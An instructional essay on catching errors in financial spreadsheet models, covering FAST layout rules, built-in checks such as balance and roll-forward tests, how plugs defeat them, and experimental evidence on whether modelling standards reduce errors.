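Suppose the lender agrees that the example company can repay its debt of 120 in six yearly instalments of 20, starting in Year 2. With the year number in row 10, one consistent formula would be:

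=IF(E$10>=2,IF(E$10<=6,20,0),0)

It contains a slip that is easy to make. Six instalments starting in Year 2 end in Year 7, not Year 6. FAST bans conditions nested inside one another and puts the timing in a separate row of ones and zeros, called a flag, which the modeller multiplies by the amount. With the same slip, the rows would be:

| | Total | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 | Y4 | Y5 | Y6 | Y7 | Y8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
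| Repayment flag | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Repayment, $000 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The flag row totals 5, but the loan agreement specifies six payments. FAST requires a total on every flag, which makes this comparison quick. The total only counts periods, however, so if the repayments ran from Year 3 to Year 8, the total would be 6 even though they started a year late.

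Nested conditions also create many cases to test. Two yes-or-no conditions have up to four combinations and five have up to 32, and the FAST Standard Organisation says modellers seldom test them properly. An IF can hide a broken reference. If a formula returns an amount when the flag is 1 and zero otherwise, and somebody deletes the amount's cell, the formula still shows zero in every year when the flag is 0. Multiplying the amount by the flag shows #REF! in every year. Hayes accepts either style as long as the modeller uses it consistently, but multiplication is safer in this respect.

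### A column for units

Excel will multiply tonnes by dollars per kilogram without complaint. Suppose part of the company's operating costs is delivery, at $0.48 per item, and it sells 25,000 items:

| Row | Label | Unit | Year 1 | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Items sold | thousand | 25 | input |
| 41 | Delivery cost per item | $ | 0.48 | input |
| 42 | Delivery costs | $000 | 0 | =E40*E41/1000 |

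The modeller divided by 1,000 to get thousands of dollars, but the number of items was already in thousands, so the correct figure is 25 × 0.48 = 12. The formula gives 0.012, which a sheet without decimal places shows as 0. Operating costs come out at 368 instead of 380 and operating profit at 92 instead of 80, and the balance sheet still balances. A reader can tell that the division is wrong only if the unit column is visible. It shows that the formula multiplies thousands of items by dollars per item, which already gives thousands of dollars.

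The same slip in the other direction would be much easier to spot, because revenue a thousand times too large would make this small company appear to have sales of $500 million. The dangerous cases are usually small costs that vanish, or conversions that partly cancel. Hayes (2020), in *Intro to Financial Modelling part 10*, gives an energy-industry example of the second. A modeller who wants revenue in pounds multiplies megawatt hours by a price in pence per kilowatt hour. A megawatt hour is 1,000 kilowatt hours and a pound is 100 pence, so the result is a tenth of the true revenue, which a reader might mistake for a bad year.

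Hayes recommends converting each ingredient to the right unit before combining them. She also argues that filling in a units column makes the modeller stop and think, so the rule prevents some slips as well as exposing others. In her experience, a common mistake is using an annual rate in a model with quarterly periods. At 8% a year, debt of 120 costs about 2.4 a quarter, but a formula that applies the full annual rate gives 9.6. A "% per year" label above quarterly columns can help the reader notice the mismatch.

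But the unit is only text, and Excel doesn't check it. Somebody can label a row "$000" because the row above has that label, and readers may then trust a wrong unit.

### A stated sign convention

The cash flow statement below shows the 5 of cash that working capital ties up in Year 1, first correctly and then reversed:

| $000 | Correct | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 56 | 56 |
| Depreciation | 40 | 40 |
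| Working capital | −5 | 5 |
| Capital spending | −60 | −60 |
| Debt repaid | −20 | −20 |
| Change in cash | 11 | 21 |

Neither column looks wrong. A negative revenue figure would stand out, but working capital can legitimately release cash in one year and absorb it in the next, and the label is too vague to show which happened.

ICAEW recommends labelling each row with its sign convention. If the label reads "Cash released by working capital (absorbed if negative)", the 5 in the second column becomes a claim that a reader can test. Working capital rose from 20 to 25, so it can't have released cash. The label exposes the mistake only to someone who makes that comparison, but without it there is nothing definite to compare. (This particular slip also puts the balance sheet out by 10, so a balance check would catch it.)

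Hayes points to a sign mistake in tax calculations that is harder to catch. Tax authorities don't let companies deduct certain costs, so the modeller adds those costs back to profit. If profit is 70 after deducting 3 of these costs, taxable profit should be 73. But if another sheet stores the cost as −3, adding it gives 67, which deducts the cost a second time. At a 20% tax rate, tax comes out at 13.4 instead of 14.6, and the balance sheet balances either way. If the add-back has its own row, a reader can see the mistake because −3 appears beside the label "Add back: disallowed costs".

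### Rules that only help the reader

FAST also calls for spaces between the arguments of a formula, consistent capitalisation and no unnecessary brackets. None of these rules would have changed the 16 or drawn attention to it, but they can save a reviewer some time and irritation when checking several hundred formulas.

Colours applied by hand can mislead because they show what the modeller intended each cell to contain. If somebody later types 14 over the tax formula, the cell keeps the colour of a calculation and looks more trustworthy than it is. The maps that Powell and colleagues used avoid this problem because the software marks each cell as a number or a formula based on its actual contents.

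## Which errors do built-in checks catch, and which slip past?

Layout rules help a reader notice a mistake, but only if someone reads the right row. Whenever the workbook recalculates, a check automatically compares two figures that should agree and shows a warning if they don't. It misses any error that leaves those two figures in agreement. When the example company's tax formula used the wrong profit figure, the balance sheet still balanced, at 389.

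### The main kinds of check

Many checks test accounting identities, which must hold regardless of how the company performs. The balance check tests whether assets equal liabilities plus equity. The cash tie tests whether closing cash in the cash flow statement equals cash on the balance sheet. A roll-forward check recalculates a closing balance from the opening balance and the year's movements, and a subtotal check adds up the parts and compares the result with the stated total.

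A range check tests whether a figure is possible. Cash can't fall below zero if the company has no overdraft, and the share of sales made on credit can't exceed 100%. An error-value check flags codes such as #REF!. A sense check tests whether a result is plausible, ideally by comparing it with a figure from outside the workbook.

To write these as formulas, the example company's balance sheet needs cell addresses:

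| Row | Line, $000 | Before Year 1 (D) | Year 1 (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Cash | 100 | 111 |
| 51 | Receivables | 50 | 60 |
| 52 | Fixed assets | 200 | 220 |
| 53 | Total assets | 350 | 391 |
| 54 | Payables | 30 | 35 |
| 55 | Debt | 120 | 100 |
| 56 | Equity | 200 | 256 |
| 57 | Liabilities plus equity | 350 | 391 |
| 60 | Debt repaid | | 20 |
| 61 | Closing cash in the cash flow statement | | 111 |

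Each formula below returns 1 if the test fails and 0 if it passes. B70 holds a tolerance of 0.01, and row 71 holds the share of sales made on credit. B72 holds last year's operating costs of 372, copied from the audited accounts, and B73 holds a permitted difference of 10%.

| Check | Formula for Year 1 |
|---|---|
| Balance check | =IF(ABS(E53-E57)>$B$70,1,0) |
| Cash tie | =IF(ABS(E50-E61)>$B$70,1,0) |
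| Debt roll-forward | =IF(ABS(D55-E60-E55)>$B$70,1,0) |
| Subtotal of assets | =IF(ABS(SUM(E50:E52)-E53)>$B$70,1,0) |
| Range: cash not negative | =IF(E50<0,1,0) |
| Range: share between 0% and 100% | =IF(OR(E71<0,E71>1),1,0) |
| Error value | =IF(ISERROR(E53-E57),1,0) |
| Sense check on operating costs | =IF(ABS(E3/$B$72-1)>$B$73,1,0) |

ABS drops the minus sign, so a shortfall triggers the check as easily as a surplus. The tolerance is there because spreadsheet programs store most decimals only approximately. Two totals that should be equal can differ by something like 0.0000000000001, according to O'Beirne (2009), in *Checks and Controls in Spreadsheets*, who suggests ignoring differences below 0.01 or whatever suits the scale of the figures. In a model in thousands of dollars, 0.01 is $10. In a model in millions it is $10,000, which might be somebody's missing invoice. A modeller who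 is tired of a red cell can also silence it by raising the tolerance, so the value belongs in a labelled cell where a reviewer will see it. (The FAST Standard Organisation, which otherwise discourages named cells, makes an exception for this one.)

The subtotal check in the table catches nothing if E53 contains =SUM(E50:E52), because it then compares the sum with itself. It becomes useful when figures move between sheets. Hynd recommends adding up the items brought in from another sheet and comparing the result with the total on that sheet, which reveals a missing row. O'Beirne's version for tables is the cross-foot, which compares the total of the row totals with the total of the column totals.

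Missing rows have also had consequences outside company finance. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a widely cited finding that growth falls sharply once public debt passes 90% of GDP. The averaging formula in their spreadsheet left out five countries (Thorne and Collins, 2026, *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*). Comparing the number of countries in the average with the number in the data would have revealed the omission. Other researchers also disputed the method.

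Specialists use many more tests. *Self-Checks In Spreadsheets* (Colver, 2010) lists about fourteen groups of tests that Colver's firm, Operis, builds into models for project finance (the financing of single ventures such as a toll road or a mine). One test recalculates the interest rate implied by each loan's cash flows and compares it with the rate in the inputs. Another checks that the balance sheet of a project with a fixed life contains only zeros at the end, because by then the project should have collected, paid or written off everything.

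### From single checks to a master flag

A model with 20 checks over 120 months has 2,400 results, more than anyone will read. FM magazine's *Excel modelling*, by the consultant Liam Bastick, therefore recommends reporting only exceptions. It is more useful to know that a balance sheet fails to balance in two places than that it balances in 9,483.

If the eight checks above sit in rows 80 to 87 and the forecast runs for ten years, in columns E to N, the master flag is a single formula:

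=MAX(E80:N87)

The MAX formula gives 1 if any check fails in any year. It is safer than adding up the differences, since a surplus of 20 in one year and a shortfall of 20 in another would add up to zero.

Colver describes a similar arrangement at Operis. A dedicated sheet holds all the tests, each giving TRUE or FALSE, and a formula combines them into one result. If any test fails, a red stripe appears across the top of every sheet. Hynd puts a link to the summary at the top left of each sheet, so someone working on the revenue sheet notices at once if a change there unbalances the model.

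Error codes can break this arrangement. If somebody deletes a cell that total assets depends on, the balance check shows #REF! instead of 1, and so does the master flag. That is at least visible, but it doesn't tell the user which test has failed. Bastick's solution is to run the error-value check first, in row 80, and have the balance check give 0 if that one has already failed:

=IF(E80=1,0,IF(ABS(E53-E57)>$B$70,1,0))

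The other checks need the same guard, but none of them helps if a modeller has wrapped the broken formula in IFERROR(…,0), which replaces any error code with zero. The zero then enters the totals as an ordinary number, and the error-value check doesn't flag it.

Some tests warn about the company rather than the model. The FAST Standard Organisation separates checks, which should never fail in any business scenario, from alerts, which mark a point of commercial interest, such as a breach of a promise to a lender. An alert should fire when a user tries a pessimistic scenario, so if alerts feed the same master flag as the balance check, users get used to seeing it red and a real fault in the model no longer stands out.

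The example company's test for negative cash could belong to either group. Cash below zero might come from a mistyped input or from a forecast that the company will run out of money, and only a person who looks into it can tell which.

Bastick's design also has a switch beside each check that turns it off by forcing it to show "OK". This is convenient while the balance sheet is half-built and can't balance, but every check has to be back on before anyone relies on the model. A second flag would show whether any check was still off.

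### What the balance check can detect

The balance check tests whether this difference is zero:

D = total assets − (liabilities + equity)

Six figures drive the example company's balance sheet in Year 1. They are profit (p), depreciation (d), the rise in receivables (r), the rise in payables (q), capital spending (k) and debt repaid (b). The model uses each of them twice, once in the cash flow statement, where it affects cash, and once in another line of the balance sheet. Profit goes to cash and to equity, for instance. With 1 for the value used in the cash flow statement and 2 for the value used elsewhere on the balance sheet, and provided that the opening balance sheet balances, the algebra gives:

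D = (p₁ − p₂) + (d₁ − d₂) − (r₁ − r₂) + (q₁ − q₂) − (k₁ − k₂) − (b₁ − b₂)

Each bracket is zero if the model uses the same value in both places, whether or not the value is right. So the check detects only errors that enter the two sides unequally. Several deliberate errors in the example company show the difference:

| Error in Year 1 | Closing cash | Total assets | Liabilities plus equity | D |
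|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 111 | 391 | 391 | 0 |
| Rise in receivables added instead of subtracted | 131 | 411 | 391 | 20 |
| Depreciation not added back | 71 | 351 | 391 | −40 |
| Tax charged on operating profit | 109 | 389 | 389 | 0 |
| Operating costs typed as 330 instead of 380 | 151 | 431 | 431 | 0 |
| Capital spending typed as 60,000 instead of 60 | −59,829 | 391 | 391 | 0 |

The reversed receivables movement puts the balance sheet out by 20, twice the movement of 10, because the cash flow statement adds 10 where it should subtract 10. A sign error always produces a difference of twice the amount. In 1995 an accountant at Fidelity's Magellan fund left the minus sign off a net capital loss of $1.3 billion, which changed the fund's estimated distribution to its shareholders by about $2.6 billion, according to Thorne and Collins; the spreadsheet had no check on that cell.

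Operating costs of 330 wrongly raise profit from 56 to 96, but the balance sheet still balances, as it did with the tax error. AAT Comment's *Study tips identifying and correcting errors part 1*, written for trainee accountants in Britain, warns that a trial balance (a list of all the accounts, with debits and credits totalled) shows only that the two totals are equal. They remain equal when the same wrong figure is entered on both sides, which accountants call an error of original entry.

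*Double Entry Bookkeeping and Error Correction* (Arya, Fellingham and colleagues, 1996) treats double entry as an error-detecting code, like the extra digits that reveal a garbled message. If a balance sheet doesn't balance, it contains at least one error. But this check alone doesn't identify the size of the error or the account it is in, and it misses two errors that offset each other.

The example company shows both limits. If the modeller leaves the debt repayment out of the cash flow statement, cash is 131 and D is 20, the same as with the reversed receivables. Someone who sees a difference of 20 can't tell which mistake caused it. Halving D and looking for a movement of 10 is a good first guess, but it may be wrong.

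Two unrelated errors can offset each other, but they rarely keep doing so once the figures change. Suppose the cash flow statement leaves out the rise in receivables, which adds 10 to D, and subtracts the rise in payables instead of adding it, which takes 10 off. D is zero and closing cash is 111, the correct figure. But if receivables rise by 4 in Year 2 and payables by 5, the first error adds 4 and the second takes off 10, so D becomes −6. This is a good reason to run every check in every period, and to run them all again after changing some inputs.

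Arya and colleagues located errors by recalculating each account from the recorded transactions. In their example, a small firm buys equipment for 80, but the equipment account shows 92. The balance check shows only that there is an error somewhere. Recalculating all six accounts gives a difference of 12 for equipment and zero for the other five, which identifies the account and the size of the error.

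A financial model can do the same with a roll-forward check for every balance sheet line, using the movements in the cash flow statement. With the receivables movement reversed, the check would calculate closing receivables as 50 − 10 = 40, against 60 on the balance sheet, while every other line agreed. The missing repayment would cause a mismatch only in debt. The checks add a handful of rows and avoid a long search for the error.

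However, roll-forward checks don't catch the incorrect operating costs of 330. Arya and colleagues' method finds inconsistencies between transactions and accounts, but a model that calculates every balance from the same wrong input is consistent.

Despite these limits, the balance check can still catch errors. One of the workbooks that agents built for Lu and colleagues met 96% of the grading criteria but failed to balance in all five forecast years.

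### Catching a wrong input

Capital spending of 60,000 leaves total assets at 391, because fixed assets rise by as much as cash falls, so no identity is broken. But the range check on cash flags a problem, because closing cash is −59,829.

The range check works here because the mistake is very large. If somebody types 160 instead of 60, closing cash is 11, which is low but possible, so the check doesn't flag the error. Typing 6 instead of 60 makes closing cash too high, at 165, so no lower limit can catch it.

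Many models also include a loan that automatically covers any shortfall, so the test for negative cash can never fail. With such a loan, capital spending of 60,000 would bring cash to zero and debt to 59,929. The modeller would also need a limit on the loan, preferably the amount the bank has agreed to lend.

Colver finds that checking the sign of a balance is effective for catching over-depreciated assets and loan repayments that continue after the loan is paid off. The balance sheet can still balance with either error.

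Sense checks are the main way to catch an input that is wrong but possible. The check on operating costs compares the forecast with the 372 in last year's accounts. Costs of 380 are 2% higher and pass, while costs of 330 are 11% lower and trigger the warning. If the mistaken entry had been 350, only 6% below last year, it would have passed. Narrowing the limit to 5% would catch it, but would also cause a false alarm in any year when costs really change by more than that.

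O'Beirne is wary of such tests. A surprising result is worth investigating, but an unsurprising one provides no information about whether the answer is correct. Expectations are also a poor guide when conditions are changing, which is when people tend to want a forecast.

The comparison figure should come from a source that the model's errors can't affect. *Leveraging User Profile and Behaviour to Design Practical Spreadsheet Controls* (2011) recommends entering figures from a separate source in designated cells and comparing the spreadsheet with them. It adds that such cross-checks help reviewers most, because they start with independently reached conclusions. Colver found such checks in the models he surveyed, but the expected number was almost always typed into the test formula, where readers can't see its source or notice that it is out of date.

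Some spreadsheet errors are noticed only after the money has been paid. In 2026, Sutter County in California received about $105 million in state education funds instead of $25 million because one row had shifted in the spreadsheet used to distribute them. The county noticed the excess and returned it, Thorne and Collins report. A shifted row can leave the overall total unchanged, so a check on the total might well have passed. Comparing each county's payment with its previous one would have been much more likely to reveal the mistake.

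Wrong dates are even harder to catch. Norway's sovereign wealth fund lost about $92 million because someone entered one wrong date in its benchmark calculation, a case that Thorne and Collins also describe. A range check can reject a date outside the model's timeline, but not a wrong date within it. As with a wrong tax rate, only a comparison with the source document would reliably reveal the mistake.

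### How a plug defeats the balance check

A plug is a figure that somebody inserts only to make a check pass. With the receivables movement reversed, total assets are 411 and liabilities plus equity are 391. A modeller who can't find the cause might add an "other assets" line of −20. That brings total assets to 391 and D to zero, so the flag turns green, but cash is still 131 when it should be 111.

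A negative asset looks odd, and a range check on signs would catch it. The missing depreciation is easier to hide because D is −40, so the plug is "other assets" of +40, which looks ordinary. To catch it, a reviewer would have to ask what the company had bought for 40.

A plug typed in as a number tends to fail when an input changes. If receivables rise by 15 instead of 10, the reversed movement puts the balance sheet out by 30, and a plug of −20 no longer covers the difference. A plug calculated by a formula is far more dangerous because it updates with every change and keeps hiding the error.

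The formula version is a standard method in finance teaching. Vélez-Pareja (2010), in *Constructing Consistent Financial Planning Models for Valuation*, quotes the textbook author Simon Benninga, who defines the plug as the item that guarantees that the two sides are equal, and says every financial planning model has one. It is usually cash, debt or stock. For the example company, with cash as the plug, the formula would be:

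cash = liabilities plus equity − receivables − fixed assets = 391 − 60 − 220 = 111

D is now zero by construction, so the balance check can't fail, whatever mistakes the model contains. If the receivables movement is reversed, the cash flow statement ends at 131 while the balance sheet shows 111, and only the cash tie and the receivables roll-forward catch the error. If the modeller also calculates the change in cash as the difference between two balance sheets, the cash tie can't fail either.

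A plug in debt is harder to catch. Cash on the balance sheet now comes from the cash flow statement, so both show 131 and the cash tie passes. Debt is whatever remains after payables and equity:

debt = 411 − 35 − 256 = 120

The company seems to owe 120, as if it had repaid nothing. The debt roll-forward still exposes this, because an opening balance of 120 less a repayment of 20 should leave 100. In general, a plug moves the discrepancy into the line it adjusts, and a check on that line can find it.

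Experts disagree about using a plug, an item calculated as whatever amount makes the balance sheet balance. Colver was surprised to find well-known American business schools teaching the practice, and says the balance test is valuable only if the modeller calculates each element of the balance sheet independently. Hynd also asks for independent calculation and rules out plugs. Even O'Beirne's paper on checks defines equity as assets less liabilities in an example of how a balance sheet balances. Vélez-Pareja objects that a plug leaves no outside test of whether the modeller has made a mistake. *Forecasting Financial Statements with No Plugs and No Circularity* (Velez-Pareja, 2011) repeats the warning that figures can be wrong while the plug makes everything look correct.

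Borrowing in a forecast has to adjust because companies borrow when they are short of cash. If a model calculates that borrowing from the cash flow statement instead of using it to plug the gap in the balance sheet, the balance check can still fail when there is an error. Suppose the company wants to hold at least 120 in cash. The cash flow statement ends at 111 before any new loan, so the company borrows 9. Cash becomes 120 and debt 109, and both sides of the balance sheet reach 400. If the receivables movement has the wrong sign, the statement ends at 131, the company borrows nothing, and the balance check reports a difference of 20.

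Vélez-Pareja builds his own models in much this way. He also advises correcting any imbalance a new item causes before adding anything else, because several mismatches together are much harder to separate. ICAEW's *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026) lists a balance sheet forced to balance with a plug among the faults to look for in models built by AI tools.

### What modellers check in practice

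Colver examined 11 project finance models from accounting firms, banks, project promoters and Operis itself. All but one had a balance check. Models from Operis and the smaller accounting firms had one formula testing the model's logic for every 3 to 14 calculation formulas, while those from the big accounting firms and the banks had one for every 200 to 250.

The survey is small, and Operis earns part of its income from reviewing other firms' models. Still, a difference of that size is unlikely to come only from how Colver counted. The most common tests in the sample checked whether the results would satisfy lenders and investors, such as whether the project repaid its loans on time. These are alerts in FAST's terms. A model can contain dozens of alerts but hardly any tests of whether its calculations are right, so the number of green cells on a check sheet is a poor guide to the sheet's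 value.

According to Colver, checks are most useful when somebody changes an existing model. For example, an analyst might add a new loan and update the financial statements but forget one supporting schedule. The check's red stripe appears as soon as the workbook recalculates. Because the model was consistent before, the analyst knows that the latest change caused the problem.

He also gives the arguments against built-in checks. A test can itself contain an error, and passing a hundred tests makes people overconfident about faults that no test covers. Checks take time to write, and some clients ask reviewers to exclude them from the review, so nobody outside the firm has examined them.

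### What makes a check informative

The table below shows which checks catch each error. Unless otherwise noted in the row, cash on the balance sheet comes from the cash flow statement. The roll-forward checks cover every line and use the movements in the cash flow statement. The last column includes both separate recalculations and comparisons with outside figures.

| Error | Balance check | Cash tie | Roll-forwards | Range checks | Error-value check | Sense check or recalculation |
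|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receivables movement reversed | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Depreciation not added back | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Receivables left out and payables reversed | From Year 2 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tax charged on operating profit | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, if it uses profit before tax |
| Operating costs typed as 330 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, against last year's 372 |
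| Capital spending typed as 60,000 | No | No | No | Yes, unless a loan covers it | No | Yes |
| Reversed receivables, hidden by "other assets" of −20 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reversed receivables, with cash as the plug | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reversed receivables, with debt as the plug | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deleted cell reference | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

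A check is informative only if its two sides can disagree, so the model has to calculate them independently. Two sums of the same cells always agree, and so do a balance sheet and its own plug. The tax error shows that separate formulas aren't always enough. This check recalculates tax from profit before tax:

=IF(ABS(E8-E7*$B$1)>$B$70,1,0)

It compares 16 with 14 and fires. But if the modeller used operating profit because they believed that interest isn't deductible, they would probably write the check with E5 instead of E7. It would then compare 16 with 16 and pass. The two formulas are separate, but the same misunderstanding lies behind both. A tax calculation by someone else, or the company's last tax return, would be a better comparison. (In a real company, the recalculation also has to allow for disallowed costs.)

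A modeller can easily test whether a check can fail by reversing the receivables movement on purpose, seeing whether the flag turns red, and then undoing the change. Similarly, when every existing test has missed a fault, Colver recommends writing a check that catches it and only then correcting the model. The modeller then sees the new check fail on a real error, and the check stays in place in case a later change brings the error back.

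## Did these standards reduce errors when people built the models?

Nobody seems to have tested a whole standard, such as FAST, by having one group build a model with it and another build the same model without it. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, listed the effect of spreadsheet standards among the questions that still needed research. Experiments have instead tested individual rules and two design methods, mostly with students working on small spreadsheets. In these experiments, planning the layout reduced errors and naming cells increased them. Keeping constants out of formulas made no visible difference to whether a new spreadsheet was correct.

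Any such rule has to work against a high starting rate of mistakes. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, averaged 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone, and got an error rate of 3.9% of cells. If a result depends on n cells, and each has the same independent chance p of being wrong, then:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each cell has a 3.9% chance of error and errors are independent, a result that depends on 100 cells has a 98% chance of being wrong. A rule that cut the error rate by three-quarters, to about 1%, would still leave a 63% chance of a wrong result.

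### Planning the workbook first

Janvrin and Morrison (1996), in *Factors influencing risks and outcomes in end-user development*, had students build a workbook with ten sheets and 51 formulas linking them. Some students first drew a data flow diagram, a map of where each figure comes from and where it goes, while others worked in their own way. According to Powell and colleagues' review, those who used the diagrams got 7% of the links wrong, against 10% for the others. If links go wrong independently, the diagrams raise the chance of getting all 51 right from about 0.5% to 2.5%.

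In a second experiment, the diagrams again reduced linking errors but had no effect on conceptual errors or oversights. In the example company, a diagram might stop someone who meant to calculate tax on profit before tax from accidentally linking to operating profit, but it wouldn't help someone who wrongly believed that interest isn't deductible.

Kruck and Sheetz (2001), in *Spreadsheet Accuracy Theory*, sorted practitioners' advice into three sets: planning and design, simpler formulas, and testing. Kruck later gave three groups of students one set each and compared them with a group that got none. The students without advice made 6.4 errors on average, while the averages for the other three groups were between 4.2 and 4.6. Such different advice helped by nearly the same amount, so perhaps any reminder to take care would have worked as well.

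An expert also rated the students' spreadsheets for ease of use and for how well they separated inputs from results. The best-rated spreadsheets averaged 4 errors and the worst-rated averaged 24. This is weak evidence that a clear layout prevents errors, because a careful student is likely to produce both a clear layout and correct formulas.

*An Evaluation of a Structured Spreadsheet Development Methodology* (2008) reports the largest effects. Rajalingham, Chadwick and Knight tested their own method, which puts inputs, workings and results on separate sheets and indents each calculation under the result that it feeds. Twenty postgraduates built a small profit and loss account in their usual way and averaged 3.6 errors. After a lesson on the method, they built it again and averaged 1.4. Practice alone doesn't explain the improvement, because another 22 students built the model twice without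 the lesson and their average fell only from 3.9 errors to 3.8.

The researchers also planted errors in finished models and asked other people to find them:

| Readers | Errors planted | Found in the ordinary layout | Found in the structured layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 undergraduates | 12 | 32.5% | 71.7% |
| 41 postgraduates | 10 | 22.8% | 52.4% |
| 23 short-course students, mostly professionals | 10 | 24.0% | 58.1% |
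| 44 postgraduates, another model | 10 | 44.3% | 67.8% |
| 23 short-course students, another model | 10 | 36.5% | 78.1% |

These differences are big enough to take seriously, but the method's inventors ran the experiments and reported no significance tests. Readers of the structured version also got a short lesson in reading it. In the building experiment, the error counts include poor practices as well as wrong numbers, so a method that forbids those practices lowers the count partly by definition.

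The method's published example also mislabels a figure, despite its orderly layout. It gives the cost of goods sold as 114,290, which in the original accounts is the figure before deducting closing stock. The cost of goods sold is 61,930. A later formula makes the correction, so gross profit is right, but anyone who reused the labelled line elsewhere would get a wrong answer.

### Constants and long formulas

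In *Investigating Effects of Common Spreadsheet Design Practices on Correctness and Maintainability*, Kulesz and Zitzelsberger (2012) tested three common rules: keep constants out of formulas, keep formulas simple, and refer only to cells above or to the left. They asked 18 people to build a spreadsheet that ranked three cars by the user's priorities. Of the 12 spreadsheets that did everything the task required, only 4 gave the right results.

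Following the rules did not predict which four spreadsheets were correct. Only one spreadsheet broke no rules, and it was wrong. More than a quarter of the spreadsheets had fewer than ten violations, and all of those were wrong too. Among the four correct spreadsheets, the share of formulas containing a constant ranged from 0 to 100%.

The researchers then gave four of the spreadsheets to other people, who had 55 minutes to add two cars and an adjustment for annual mileage. Leaving out the original builders, who also took part, the results were:

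| Spreadsheet | Complex formulas | Formulas with constants | Formulas referring right or down | Correct after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0% | 82% | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1 of 6 |
| 3 | 1% | 6% | 17% | 2 of 6 |
| 4 | 16% | 40% | 16% | 1 of 6 |

Kulesz and Zitzelsberger see a trend here, because the spreadsheet with the fewest violations produced the most correct changes. The evidence for it is very weak, and they call the results "not very dependable". Nobody changed Spreadsheet 1 correctly, although it had no constants in its formulas and the people who received it claimed more advanced skills. Still, any benefit appeared only when people changed the model, as one would expect from a rule against constants.

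Other experiments give these rules some support. Teo and Tan found in 1997 that people who put more constants in their formulas also made more logic errors, although this correlation doesn't show that the constants caused the errors. In Panko's 1999 experiment, inspectors missed errors in complex formulas more often than in simple ones. Lerch observed more mechanical errors when a formula referred to cells that were in both a different row and a different column. This indirectly supports FAST's practice of listing a calculation's ingredients directly above it. But the ingredients are themselves links, and Janvrin and Morrison's students got links wrong 7 to 10% of the time.

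Simply making formulas visible may not help people find many more errors. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996) had 113 MBA students look for eight errors, some with the formulas visible and some with only the numbers. The students found about half the errors, and those who could see the formulas did no better.

### Named cells

The standards disagree about named cells, and in the experiments FAST's advice against them comes out better, at least for beginners.

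In *An Exploratory Analysis of the Impact of Named Ranges* (2009), McKeever, McDaid and Bishop gave 21 computing students a spreadsheet with 42 planted errors and 152 named ranges. The students corrected 44% of the errors in formulas, compared with 63% for an earlier group that had the same spreadsheet without names. The gap was widest where a formula used the wrong cell (39% against 68%), the mistake names are meant to make obvious. However, the earlier group were accounting and finance students, and 152 names was more than most modellers would use.

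McKeever and McDaid (2010), in *How do Range Names Hinder Novice Debugging Performance?*, dealt with both problems by assigning 29 students at random and using only 12 names. The gap shrank, but students with names still corrected fewer of the errors (59%, compared with 66% for those without), a difference on the edge of statistical significance. They also did worse on formula errors that had nothing to do with names, possibly because the names distracted them or made them overconfident.

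*Effect of Range Naming Conventions on Reliability and Development Time* (McKeever and McDaid, 2011) reports a third experiment, in which 32 students wrote formulas that each added seven figures. They got 22 of 192 formulas wrong when they used range names, compared with 10 of 192 when they used ordinary cell references. Students made no mistakes with names that each began with a different word, such as ArnottsSales and ClearysSales, but they confused or left out names such as GAPSecWages and GAPSupWages. When the names followed no pattern, a formula took three to four times as long to write.

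These students had to pick names from a list and could not click on the cells, which isn't how most people work. McKeever and McDaid also say their conclusions don't cover experts who use names regularly. These experiments did not test the Operis practice of naming whole rows.

| Rule | Experimental evidence |
|---|---|
| Plan the structure before building | Supports it: fewer wrong links (Janvrin and Morrison), fewer errors overall (Kruck) |
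| Separate inputs, workings and results | Supports it, but only as part of a larger method (Rajalingham and colleagues) |
| Keep constants out of formulas | Mixed: fewer logic errors (Teo and Tan), no link with correct results (Kulesz and Zitzelsberger) |
| Keep formulas short | Mixed: errors easier to find (Panko), no link with correct results (Kulesz and Zitzelsberger) |
| Name cells | Against it, for beginners (McKeever and McDaid) |
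| One formula per row, roll-forwards, timing flags, units, sign conventions, built-in checks | Apparently none |

The last row contains most of the rules that make a model look professional. Some of them, such as the balance check, hardly need an experiment to show that they can work. But nobody has measured whether requiring people to write the checks reduces errors in the finished model, or whether the extra work distracts them from the calculations.

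### What audits of working models add

Audits of real models, which are larger and more varied than any in a laboratory, consistently find that errors are common. Panko's summary of seven audits found errors in 94% of the 88 spreadsheets covered.

The figures for individual cells are less reliable. Panko's average error rate of 5.2% of cells comes mainly from 30 project finance models that the consultancy Mercer reviewed. Powell and colleagues note that Mercer's reviewers queried 6.9% of the distinct formulas in first drafts, and that a query isn't necessarily an error. The models also went through six revisions on average before they were finished. With about 2,182 distinct formulas per model, 6.9% would be roughly 150 queries, so even specialist modellers' drafts need a lot of correction.

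None of these audits compares models that follow a standard with models that don't. The closest is a KPMG survey of financial models, which *A Structured Methodology for Spreadsheet Modelling* (2008) describes. KPMG found major errors in 95% of the models and judged 59% to be poorly designed. Even if all of the 5% without major errors were among the 41% with acceptable designs, 36 of every 41 acceptably designed models would still contain a major error. (Powell and colleagues give KPMG's error figure as 91%, which would make it 32 of 41.) Among the models that dealt with tax, 92% had significant tax errors.

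A better audit could follow the method of *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), in which researchers examined 25 spreadsheets from five organisations and discussed every problem with the person who had built the spreadsheet. They classed each problem as an error, a poor practice or neither, then corrected the errors and recorded how much the result changed. Auditing matched sets of FAST and non-FAST models this way would come close to showing whether the standard reduces errors. The comparison would also have to measure compliance, because firms that adopt rules don't necessarily follow them. *Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008) cites Butler's observation that businesses rarely write good practice into their procedures, and that even when they do, people largely ignore it.

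### The dispute over experience

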